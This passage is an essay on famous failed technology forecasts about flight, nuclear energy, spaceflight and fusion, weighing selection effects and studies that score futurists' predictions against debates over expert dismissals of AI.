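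Newcomb returned to the subject in the *Independent* on 22 October 1903 (Futility Closet, *Second Thoughts*, 2024), exactly eight weeks before Orville and Wilbur Wright flew. In the version reprinted in his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), he wrote that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could carry people long distances through the air. He thought this had been demonstrated as completely as any physical fact could be.

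The geometry is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A wing's lift depends on its speed as well as its area:

lift ∝ area × speed²

A wing that has to carry twice as much per square foot must move √2 times as fast, or about 41% faster. Under the scaling law, a larger copy of a flying machine can still fly, but it has to fly faster. Newcomb knew that speed provides lift, and wrote in the same essay that a flat surface ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second. But he doubted that anyone could build a light enough engine, or land safely at such a speed.

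Newcomb's point about engines was serious. A flying machine doubled in every dimension weighs eight times as much and must fly 1.41 times as fast, so it needs about eleven times the power. Newcomb calculated that an engine of twice the size would give less than eight times the power, so larger machines need engines that produce more power per pound. But he considered only steam and electricity, while car makers were quickly improving the petrol engine. The Wrights built a petrol engine of about 12 horsepower. They solved the landing problem by using far more wing area, about 510 square feet. Their machine flew at roughly 30 miles an hour, and when it landed against a strong wind, it moved over the ground no faster than a person can run.

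In 1901 Newcomb pictured a wing as a stiff sheet of metal, though his later essay also allowed for cloth supported by wires. The Wrights stretched cloth over wooden frames and stacked two wings, joined by struts and wires, which made the structure both large and light. Newcomb had come close to considering this kind of solution. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a designer could escape the scaling law by changing the model, in effect combining many small machines, instead of enlarging it. Newcomb agreed that his law applied only to machines "on the same model", but he asked how anybody would combine the forces of the small machines and went on as if the question had no answer.

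Newcomb also overlooked evidence that was already available. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about two thousand glider flights in the 1890s. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned steam-powered model weighing about 25 pounds for more than half a mile in 1896, five years before Newcomb predicted a flyer that could carry only an insect. Newcomb did mention Hiram Maxim, whose machine had risen from its rails under its own power. But because Maxim never followed up the experiment, Newcomb concluded that the difficulties were probably insurmountable.

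Newcomb expected his critics to answer him with a list of experts' past mistakes. He replied in advance that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is a bad inference, citing squaring the circle, which mathematicians had proved impossible. Although he was right about the inference, he was wrong about aeroplanes, and his own mistake soon appeared on such lists. When Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* opened with Newcomb's "demonstration".

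Taken literally, Newcomb's claim ruled out only long flights, so the Wrights' flights eight weeks later, on 17 December 1903, did not disprove it. The best of them covered 852 feet, and the Wrights didn't reach 24 miles until October 1905. But his reasons applied equally to short flights, and he reprinted the essay after the 1905 flight.

Another astronomer, William Pickering, made a similar mistake a few years after the first flights. He reasoned that the power an aeroplane needs rises with the cube of its speed. If 30 horsepower gave 40 miles an hour, 100 miles an hour would take about 470 horsepower (30 × 2.5³), so he concluded that aeroplanes could not compete with racing cars. His calculation assumed that the design would not change. In 1912, a much more streamlined French monoplane passed 100 miles an hour on about 140 horsepower.

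The physicist Lord Kelvin is on most lists of failed predictions. The Irish Times' *Future imperfect* says he declared in 1899 that "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", but it gives no source, and other lists give other dates. There is better evidence for a letter he wrote in December 1896, seven years before the Wrights flew, declining to join the Aeronautical Society because he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning. He plainly didn't believe in aeroplanes, but he gave no technical reason that anyone could check.

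The *New York Times* editorial of 9 October 1903 is even weaker evidence about experts, because it was a journalist's reaction to one failed launch two days earlier, when Langley's full-sized machine fell into the Potomac. The journalist joked scornfully that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in one million to ten million years, based on how long evolution might take to give a bird wings. On the same day, Orville Wright noted in his diary that the brothers had started assembling their machine, which flew 69 days later. A better example of expert dismissal is George Melville, the US Navy's chief engineer, who called hopes of flight "wholly unwarranted, if not absurd".

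Of the forecasters in this group, only Wilbur Wright was trying to build a flying machine himself. By his own account to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908, he told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. That summer, their new glider had produced far less lift than the published tables predicted. The brothers then built a small wind tunnel, measured the lift of different wing shapes themselves, and had a much better glider within a year.

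### Nuclear energy

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science about experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. The next day's *Times*, quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported that he called this "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine.

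He had a good technical reason. Protons and nuclei both have a positive charge, so they repel each other. A proton that hits a nucleus may release more energy than it carried, but nearly all protons miss, and accelerating every one takes energy. Backreaction compares getting power this way to making antimatter at the CERN laboratory for use as fuel.

But Rutherford's claim went beyond protons. According to his biographer A. S. Eve, quoted in an editors' note to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), he said that physicists could not control atomic energy to any commercially useful extent and were "not likely ever to be able to do so". Newspapers made the claim sound even broader. Two days after the speech, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) told New Zealand readers that experiments had proved hopes of releasing atomic energy to be moonshine, without mentioning protons.

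The best reason to doubt Rutherford was the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's own laboratory in 1932. A neutron has no charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* notes that the *Times* mentioned neutrons briefly but gave the impression that Rutherford preferred protons because their charge let physicists accelerate them.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in London. He was crossing Southampton Row when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A neutron splits a nucleus, which releases energy and two more neutrons. These split two more nuclei, and the number of splits doubles with each round. In a large enough lump of the right material, the reaction keeps itself going, so nobody has to supply energy for each collision. After eighty doublings, a single round would split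 nearly half a kilogram of uranium.

It is plausible but not certain that Szilard had the idea the next day. He said only that he was in London at about the time of the meeting. Rhodes's *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of a history of the atomic bomb, dates the idea to the morning of Tuesday 12 September, while the American Nuclear Society dates it to that afternoon. BBC's *A Point of View* notes that Szilard told the story twice, with slightly different details.

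Szilard had only an idea, because he didn't know of any element that would sustain a chain reaction. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked suitable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He wanted £2,000 to test all the elements one by one, and the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money for him but failed. Szilard patented his idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. On 21 December 1938, after more failed experiments, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work.

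That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium splits in two when it absorbs a neutron, a process called fission. Szilard heard about it in January and cancelled his withdrawal. His letter is arguably a better example than Rutherford's speech of Yudkowsky's claim that a breakthrough can feel equally remote whether it is two years away or fifty. Szilard had believed in the chain reaction longer than anyone and worked on it for five years, but he gave up just as Hahn and Strassmann made the discovery he needed.

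Enrico Fermi started up the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, on 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech. It initially produced half a watt. The atomic bomb came twelve years after the speech, but reactors did not supply electricity to a public grid until the mid-1950s. Rutherford had been talking about useful power, so it took about twenty years to prove him wrong.

Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" in early 1939, when he had already thought of the idea independently. Szilard wanted physicists to keep the subject secret and asked Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi so. In Szilard's account, Fermi first responded "Nuts!" and gave his estimate of ten per cent only when Szilard and Rabi went to his office to ask what he meant. Szilard thought he and Fermi were both trying to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard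 took it to mean assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions.

Fermi had been unsure whether uranium gives off neutrons when it splits, and whether these could keep a reaction going. On 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn showed in a single afternoon that it does give off neutrons, and Fermi confirmed this with a different experiment. Later that spring, Fermi and Szilard measured more neutrons coming out of a mixture of uranium and water than the uranium absorbed. They believed such a system would sustain a chain reaction, until the physicist George Placzek explained why it wouldn't. Within months, Fermi had gone from giving the reaction a one-in-ten chance to being too optimistic about a particular design.

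*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is harder on Fermi. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what physical argument could have justified "Nuts!". Some of Fermi's defenders suggest he may have reasoned that the Earth would already have exploded if such reactions were possible. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can always find arguments about that good against true claims. Their question is fair, since Szilard doesn't report any argument from Fermi. But they also write that Fermi remained a sceptic almost until he ran the reactor, and that he lost the argument about secrecy. Szilard remembered that Fermi believed in the uranium-water design in 1939 and won the first dispute over publication, so the neutron results appeared in the *Physical Review* that April.

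### Spaceflight

In January 1920 a *New York Times* editorial writer mocked Robert Goddard, an American physicist who had proposed sending a rocket to the Moon. The writer claimed that a rocket could not work in a vacuum because it would have nothing to push against, and that Goddard seemed to lack the physics taught in high schools. A rocket needs no air to push against, because the exhaust gas it throws backwards pushes it forwards. Goddard had already fired small rockets in a vacuum chamber and reported that they worked better there than in air. A German V-2 rocket reached space in 1944, and the newspaper printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon. The mistake is as clear as any in this section, but it was again made by a journalist rather than an expert.

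Arthur C. Clarke, the science-fiction writer and an early campaigner for spaceflight, collected several mistaken predictions by scientists in a 1962 book, and Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) reprints a chapter of it. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton argued that a journey to the Moon was "basically impossible", 33 years before a Soviet probe hit it. He calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories of energy to escape the Earth's gravity, whereas a gram of nitroglycerine contains fewer than 1,500. Both figures were about right, but the fuel can burn near the Earth and give its energy to a much smaller payload, so the fuel itself doesn't have to escape. Kerosene and liquid oxygen also hold more energy for their weight than nitroglycerine does.

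J. W. Campbell, a Canadian astronomer, published a more sophisticated calculation in 1941. He found that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the true figure at about one ton. Campbell's mathematics was sound, but he had chosen a very wasteful route and such a low acceleration that the rocket burned most of its fuel fighting gravity. It is surprisingly easy to be wrong by a factor of a million here. In the simplest case, the ratio of a rocket's starting weight to its final weight is

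e^(v/u)

where *v* is the total change of speed it needs and *u* is the speed of its exhaust. A ratio of about 2,000 (one ton per pound) requires *v*/*u* to be about 7.6, and a ratio of two billion requires 21.4. Overestimating the necessary speed less than threefold is therefore enough to turn one ton into a million.

The two British Astronomers Royal are harder to judge. Richard Woolley reviewed a book about rockets for *Nature* in 1936 and found "difficulties of so fundamental a nature" that he dismissed spaceflight as essentially impracticable. The book had reminded readers that people once thought heavier-than-air flight was impossible. Woolley replied that such an analogy may be misleading, and that he believed it was in this case. He was one of the first scientists to reject in print the argument from past mistakes, 21 years before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial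 satellite.

When Woolley became Astronomer Royal in January 1956, reporters asked whether he had changed his mind, and he told them that space travel was "utter bilge". He was talking mainly about human spaceflight and its cost. He doubted that anybody would ever pay for it, and thought that astronomers would learn more if governments spent the same amount on telescopes. Sputnik, launched 21 months later, carried no passengers and so did not prove him wrong. Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961 did, along with the vast sums that the United States then spent on reaching the Moon. Woolley had misjudged what governments would want, a subject on which astronomers have no special knowledge.

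His predecessor, Harold Spencer Jones, supposedly said "Space travel is bunk" two weeks before Sputnik. The quotation is weak evidence because it comes from the same unsourced list in The Irish Times as Kelvin's, and the list describes Spencer Jones as Astronomer Royal in 1957, when Woolley already had the job.

Clarke thought that Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, made the most damaging mistake. In December 1945 Bush told a Senate committee that a rocket able to carry an atomic bomb accurately for 3,000 miles was "impossible for many years". The Soviet Union first flew an intercontinental missile nearly twelve years later, in August 1957, so his forecast was defensible. But he then said, "I think we can leave that out of our thinking." This was poor advice, because missiles take many years to develop. According to Clarke, the Pentagon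 virtually abandoned long-range rockets for almost five years, while the Soviet Union built the large rocket that later launched Sputnik.

### Failures of nerve and imagination

Clarke sorted such mistakes into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but can't accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* reprints the chapter on imagination, which contains Clarke's first law: when a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says that something is impossible, he is "very probably wrong".

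He classed Newcomb's mistake as a failure of nerve and Rutherford's as a failure of imagination. The other cases mostly fit too:

| Speaker | Claim | Time until the event | Worked on the technology? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelvin, 1896 | No faith in flight except by balloon | 7 years | No | Nerve |
| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | No human flight for 50 years | 2 years | Yes | Imagination |
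| *New York Times*, 1903 | Flight in 1–10 million years | 69 days | No | Nerve |
| Newcomb, 1903 | No long flights by known means | 8 weeks to a short flight, 2 years to 24 miles | No | Nerve |
| *New York Times*, 1920 | Rockets can't work in a vacuum | 24 years | No | Nerve |
| Rutherford, 1933 | Atoms won't provide useful power | 9 years to a reactor, about 20 to public electricity | Yes | Imagination |
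| Fermi, 1939 | 10% chance of a chain reaction | Under 4 years | Yes | Neither |
| Woolley, 1956 | Space travel is "utter bilge" | 21 months to Sputnik, 5 years to Gagarin | No | Nerve |

Newcomb could imagine people flying if somebody discovered a way to control gravity, but he wrongly thought that flight required such a discovery. Nuclear energy did require a discovery, because nobody knew about fission when Rutherford dismissed it in 1933. Wilbur Wright lacked accurate measurements of lift, which didn't exist until he and his brother made them. Fermi fits neither group, because he said openly that the missing facts might turn out either way. The *New York Times* writer of 1920 got the physics wrong, but the correct physics was in print, so a failure of nerve is the closest fit.

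Clarke's distinction is useful because people can look for a failure of nerve before the outcome is known, by checking whether the sceptic has answered the best published work on the other side. Goddard had already published calculations that showed where Bickerton and Campbell went wrong, and neither had answered them. Nobody can check for a failure of imagination in the same way. In 1934 Szilard hoped that beryllium would sustain a chain reaction, but there was no undiscovered fact that would have made it work. Only in hindsight can we tell Rutherford's failure of imagination from a physicist's correct doubts about beryllium.

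Clarke called his first law a fact of observation, but he looked for forecasts that had failed, so his examples can't show how often eminent scientists are wrong when they say "impossible". He was also more cautious about nuclear energy than his law suggests. He thought that harnessing it was inevitable once fission was discovered, but that it could have taken most of a century without a war. If he was right, Rutherford looks badly wrong partly because governments spent enormous sums on the bomb, and no physicist in 1933 could have predicted that spending from physics.

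### Aird's objections and the replies

Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting?* goes through the flight and nuclear cases one by one, and several readers disagreed with him in the comments.

Aird questions whether Rutherford meant what he said. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and played down the prospect because he feared a new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise reports that Rutherford feared people might release this energy before they had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, the speech wasn't a bad forecast. Ord replies that the public would still have been wrong to trust a leading authority's confident statement. Aird accepts this only for subjects where experts have a motive to hide what they think. Jenkin's theory is possible, but it isn't needed to explain the speech, because Rutherford's stated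 reason was true of protons and he could easily have believed the rest.

Aird also points out that Rutherford's remark provoked Szilard into looking for a way round it, so the timing was less of a coincidence than it sounds. One reader thought this strengthened the case against trusting expert denials. Rutherford could hardly have expected his denial to inspire the discovery, and if confident denials regularly did this, they would be even less trustworthy than Ord claims. Aird partly agreed, though he doubted that forecasts backfire often. The reader was right that the provocation doesn't excuse Rutherford. However, the one-day gap is very weak evidence of how close the idea was, because Szilard might not have had it that week if he hadn't read the newspaper. Rutherford's speech still shows that the leading expert on a subject can misjudge whether a technology is possible even if he is right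 about every method he has considered.

Szilard had only Fermi's "Nuts!" to go on until Rabi asked for a number and Fermi said 10%. Aird thinks that estimate may have been reasonable. A reader replied that the number was a distraction, because in early 1939 even Fermi didn't know the most important facts about fission, so the case shows that new technology is hard to forecast whether he said 10% or 0.001%. That is true, but the number still matters for judging Fermi, because 10% is a fair way to express that kind of ignorance and 0.001% would not have been. The same reader observed that Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars would sound very different if everyone knew that experts mean 10% when they use dismissive language, but doubted that most AI sceptics would give a number as high as Fermi's if asked. Fermi's case is therefore good evidence about how experts talk but poor evidence about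 how well they forecast.

Wilbur Wright's remark that flight was fifty years away has the weakest source, his own speech seven years later. Aird suggests that he may have invented the story to improve the tale of his success, misremembered it, or made the remark in a moment of frustration. And since he made it privately to his brother, it is weak evidence about the forecasts that experts publish. A reader correctly complained that Aird had no evidence for any of these explanations, but the burden of proof is at least as much on people who use the remark as a forecast. The brothers' behaviour also fits frustration fairly well, because they went straight back to work. Even so, the story shows how quickly an insider's outlook can change, because Wilbur's gloomy remark was followed by a few months of wind-tunnel measurements and then a glider that worked.

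Yudkowsky also uses the bomb to argue that outsiders may see no sign of a technology until it exists, since most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the news of Hiroshima. Aird replied in 2020 that the bomb was a secret wartime military project that even Harry Truman knew nothing about as vice president, whereas AI research was fairly open. Kokotajlo answered that he expected the research to be closed by the time the dramatic advances came, which is when openness matters. Anthropic's redactions to METR's 2026 report make this prediction look better now than it did then, but METR could still publish its conclusion, which nobody did for the Manhattan Project.

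Aird's last objection is that hand-picked cases can't show how often experts fail. Kokotajlo replied that they are still informative if there weren't many to pick from. If flight and nuclear weapons are two of the hundred most important technologies, then at least 2% of such technologies took almost the whole world by surprise. Another reader thought that doubts like Aird's could exclude almost any failed forecast, because anyone who looks hard enough can find a reason not to count it as a serious one. The best protection against this is to apply the same tests to every case, whether or not the expert turned out to be right.

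One such test is whether the speaker worked on the technology. The clearest errors came from two newspaper writers and several astronomers who had never tried to build the machines they dismissed. The astronomers' mistakes show that general scientific eminence is a poor qualification for ruling out an invention. But AI researchers who talk about AI are discussing their own field, as Rutherford, Fermi and Wilbur Wright were, and those three cases are less clear. Rutherford may have been hiding his real opinion, Fermi gave a sensible probability, and Wright made his prediction in conversation with his brother.

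## How often technology forecasts fail, in both directions

People still quote the scientists who dismissed flight, nuclear energy and spaceflight because those scientists turned out to be wrong. When a scientist dismisses an idea that then comes to nothing, the dismissal is correct but uninteresting, and people rarely repeat it. Because of this selection effect, a collection of famous dismissals will consist almost entirely of mistakes, no matter how often experts are wrong.

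A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose experts confidently dismiss 1,000 proposed technologies and are wrong about 20 of them. Half of the wrong dismissals and one in a thousand of the correct ones become famous. A reader then hears of ten wrong dismissals and about one correct one, and concludes that experts are wrong nine times in ten. The true figure is one in fifty, but the reader can't work that out without knowing about the dismissals that never became famous.

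Stories about failed predictions also change as people retell them. A Quartz list of twenty such predictions wrongly describes Newcomb's October 1903 magazine essay as a paper in an academic journal. It also includes a 1943 quote from Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, that there was a world market for "maybe five computers", with a note that the exact wording is disputed. But nobody has found a record of Watson saying anything of the kind. The most likely origin is a speech that his son, Thomas Watson Jr., gave to IBM's shareholders in 1953. IBM had shown the plans for one new machine to about twenty possible customers, expecting five orders, and received eighteen. If that is the source, people turned a low sales estimate for a single model into a dismissal of the whole computer industry.

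### Dismissals that were right

In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines or attempts to square the circle. Physicists did not establish the conservation of energy, which rules out such machines, until about seventy years later, and mathematicians did not prove that squaring the circle is impossible until more than a century after the announcement. The Academy was right about both, but few people have heard of its decision.

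Cold fusion is a more recent example. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had sustained a nuclear reaction at room temperature. Many physicists rejected the claim within weeks, because fusion on that scale should have given off enough radiation to kill the experimenters and other laboratories could not reliably reproduce the result. *State of the Union* (Fumento 2017), a critical history of fusion research, describes a similar episode in 2002, when researchers reported fusion in beakers of acetone. Sceptics questioned the claim from the start, and later investigations led to two findings of research misconduct.

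The confident dismissals of perpetual motion and cold fusion were right, but they were fairly easy calls. Perpetual motion contradicts basic physics, and others could test cold fusion by repeating the experiment. An expert who dismisses a machine that nobody has yet tried to build has neither advantage. We can therefore infer little from these two cases about how often experts are right when the question is hard.

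### Fusion power

Controlled nuclear fusion is the best-known case of experts predicting a technology too early. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as happens in the sun. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control it within two decades. In 1958 John Cockcroft, director of the British fusion project ZETA, said he was 90% certain that ZETA had achieved fusion, but the project later retracted the claim. A 1980 US law set a national goal of running a demonstration plant by about 2000. By 2017, according to Fumento, supporters had been saying for sixty years that fusion was thirty years away.

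The physics of fusion was harder than forecasters expected. Hydrogen nuclei repel each other, so in a reactor they fuse in useful numbers only if the gas is hotter than the centre of the sun. The gas cools and picks up impurities if it touches a wall, so engineers either hold it away from the walls with magnetic fields or use lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so fast that it fuses before it can fly apart. For decades both methods used more energy than they produced. In the 1990s the Joint European Torus, a large magnetic machine in England, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating.

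Early optimism about fusion power probably came partly from a misleading comparison with fission. Mark Palko, whom the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes in *We're putting together a list of big, high profile goals*, points out that it took only about a decade to get from the atomic bomb to a reactor that fitted inside a submarine. The hydrogen bomb, which uses fusion, came in 1952, and it was natural to expect a fusion reactor to follow as quickly. People who extrapolate from one technology's surprising success to the next can therefore be as wrong as Newcomb was.

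Supporters of fusion reply that the early dates depended on money that never came. A US government plan from 1976 gave different dates for different budgets and warned that with the smallest budget a practical reactor might never arrive. Spending later fell below even that. This is a fair defence of the plan, but money doesn't explain all of the delay. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, was originally due to reach full fusion in 2023. By 2017 the project had moved the date to 2035, and in 2024 it moved the date again to 2039, although its estimated cost had grown fourfold.

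Fusion also shows how much a forecaster's record can depend on when it is checked. In 1995 Stephen Bodner, a physicist who had worked on laser fusion, published a paper predicting that the planned National Ignition Facility in California would not achieve ignition, a fusion reaction that sustains itself. The laboratory missed its own targets of 2010 and 2012, and in 2013 it got 14 kilojoules of fusion energy from 1,800 kilojoules of laser light, less than 1%. Anyone who scored Bodner's forecast in 2017, as Fumento in effect did, would have marked it correct. In December 2022, 27 years after Bodner's paper, the laboratory proved him wrong when it got 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light and announced ignition. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so this was still a long way from a power station.

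### "Too cheap to meter"

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". This became one of the most famous failed forecasts about energy. Strauss was a former investment banker who had never built a reactor, and like the astronomers who dismissed flight, he was making a prediction about other people's engineering. In 1951 C. Guy Suits, the research director of General Electric, had called atomic power an exceptionally costly way to obtain energy. Some historians think Strauss meant fusion, which the United States was then working on in secret, but the public took him to mean ordinary nuclear reactors.

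The promise failed because fuel is only a small part of the price of electricity. A reactor needs very little uranium, but building it, making it safe, paying interest on the loans and disposing of the waste are all expensive, as are the wires that carry the power to homes. If fuel made up a tenth of a household's bill, free fuel would cut the bill by only a tenth.

Official forecasters were also much too optimistic. The US government once projected that the country would have about 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, but the actual figure was 98. It projected growth of almost 700 gigawatts in the 1990s alone, but capacity fell slightly that decade. Energy modelers in the early 1970s generally assumed that demand would keep rising as it had when oil was cheap, but the price shocks later that decade ended this growth.

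Gelman suspects that flying cars were always a bit of a joke, because the problems of energy use and air traffic were obvious. If he is right, they are a weak example of a failed expert promise, just as a newspaper's mockery is a weak example of a failed expert dismissal. Palko's other examples are better because people in charge of the work set the targets. In 1964, the US National Institutes of Health started a programme to put an artificial heart into a person by the end of the decade, which Palko counts as a miss. But he was looking for goals that had proved harder than people expected, so his list also has a selection effect.

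### Studies that score every forecast

To avoid the selection effect, a researcher has to choose a document or a forecaster first and then score every forecast, including the boring ones. Several people have done this.

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to "What were they thinking?". About 45 of the 100 had an average rating in the top two categories, which counted as right. The panel gave high ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers by business, and its lowest to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the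 forecasts about computers and communications were right, far more than in other fields.

It is hard to know whether 45% is good, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 ideas, as Luke Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. He also argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept roughly even bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favour correspond to a probability of 83%, so they must have thought each item on the main list at least that likely. The economist John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, thinks their basic mistake was assuming that change would continue at its historical pace. Anyone who assumed this in 1966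 would have expected far more progress in materials, transport and medicines than happened, and would have underestimated progress only in electronics.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) uses the strictest rule for dates. It counts a forecast as successful only if the actual wait was within 30% of the predicted wait. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years passed, but only 14% of longer ones did. The rule's main weakness is that it doesn't distinguish between technologies that came much earlier than forecast, came much later or never came.

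*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more, taken from 16 reports on technology, population, economics and other subjects. Of the 128 technology forecasts that Mullins's team could check, 37% succeeded. That is more than twice the earlier figure for long-range forecasts, even though Mullins had worked on both studies, so the result evidently depends heavily on which documents are chosen. Her team could check only 57% of the usable forecasts, and those may have been the clearer ones. Forecasts obtained by asking experts did especially badly, at 16%, but nearly all of these came from a single RAND report of 1964. Some of that report's forecasts were so vague that they seemed to describe things that already existed, such as a light rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, when the bazooka had been around since 1942.

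The result most favourable to forecasters comes from the US Army. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assesses 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020, taken from five sources from the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored their accuracy from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, networks and computing averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

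The scoring was generous. A forecast counted as true if any country had a fully tested prototype, sold the system, or used it even experimentally, so a forecast could be scored as correct even if the technology made no difference in combat. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "this may be possible if research succeeds" into "this will exist", which could have lowered or raised the forecasters' scores. The most important weakness, which they acknowledge, is that they did not count technologies that arrived unpredicted. A forecaster who named three obvious things and missed the most important invention of the period would score 100%. Kott and Perconti also published two years before the forecasts fell due.

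### Can futurists be "fine" and 7% accurate?

Two people who scored individual futurists reached very different conclusions. The programmer Dan Luu took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that most had made too few predictions precise enough to score. Of the rest, the inventor Ray Kurzweil was right about 4 out of 59 (7%), the physicist Michio Kaku about 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon about 10%. Luu marked predictions exactly as written, so near misses counted as wrong. Luu thinks these futurists failed because they extended trends in subjects they understood only superficially. Dixon, for instance, correctly predicted that phone lines would get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many by 2005.

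Luu found that people with deep knowledge of their own industry did much better. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, got about half of his predictions right. But Luu chose Yegge and the other successful forecasters from memory, because they were known to have good records. Luu admits that this is another selection effect, and it weakens the evidence for trusting domain experts.

Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) examines forecasts by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were chosen as writers famous for their science fiction rather than for being right. A research group searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions made at least thirty years in advance. Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%, excluding predictions that were ambiguous or narrowly wrong. Counting all of those as failures lowers the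 scores to 35%, 40% and 28%.

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who correctly said in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He was much less impressed by Heinlein, who got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right. Heinlein also correctly predicted that some things would not happen, such as time travel, but Karnofsky gave him little credit for these predictions because they seemed obvious. That is reasonable, but it shows how correct dismissals can count for little even in a study designed to be fair, because predicting that a technology won't appear looks easy after it has failed to appear.

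Luu and Karnofsky reached different verdicts partly because they judged different people by different standards. Luu asked whether anyone should rely on futurists, while Karnofsky asked whether thinking about the distant future is hopeless. A forecaster who gets 40% of bold predictions right is unreliable but well worth listening to. Karnofsky also had a reason to want a favorable verdict, because he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had told him that such forecasts never work.

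Luu accused Karnofsky of rounding up, and used an earlier assessment of Kurzweil as an example. Volunteers had rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 from true to false, and Karnofsky relied on the total number of votes in each category. Luu objected that the volunteers had skipped different questions, and found that only three predictions had an average rating close to "true". *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a forum post replying to Luu, found 14 predictions in the same ratings for which "true" was the most common vote. Kurzweil's hit rate was therefore either 3% or 13%, depending on how one combines the votes.

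### Sudden jumps

AI Impacts, the group behind several of the surveys of AI researchers, avoided the problem of scoring forecasts by studying the technologies themselves. It looked for single events that moved some measure of performance far ahead of its previous trend. It found ten clear cases where the jump equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The ten included the first nuclear weapons, measured by energy released per unit of weight, and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

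These cases are a less biased sample than a list of quotations, because AI Impacts chose them without regard to whether a famous scientist had said something foolish. They aren't a random sample, since AI Impacts looked where people suspected a jump in performance, and such a jump may not surprise the people working on the technology. But the results give some reason to think that nuclear weapons, at least, are an unusual example to reason from. When a technology improves gradually, sceptics have time to notice and quietly change their minds, so they don't leave behind an embarrassing quotation from just before it succeeded.

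### Wrong about the date, or wrong about the possibility

The reply to Luu also objects to treating all wrong forecasts alike. Suppose that in 1960 one person predicts something for 2010 and it happens in 2011, while another predicts something for 1965 and it still hasn't happened by 2010. Both are wrong, but the first person understood the technology very well. The studies treat late arrivals in different ways, which helps explain why their results differ so much:

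| Study | Forecasts scored | Result | How it treats a technology that arrives late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 45% right | "Not yet", which does not count as right |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | 14% right beyond ten years | Wrong if late by more than 30% of the predicted wait |
| Mullins | 128 on technology | 37% right | The same 30% rule |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Average score 0.76 | Partial credit if some of it exists |
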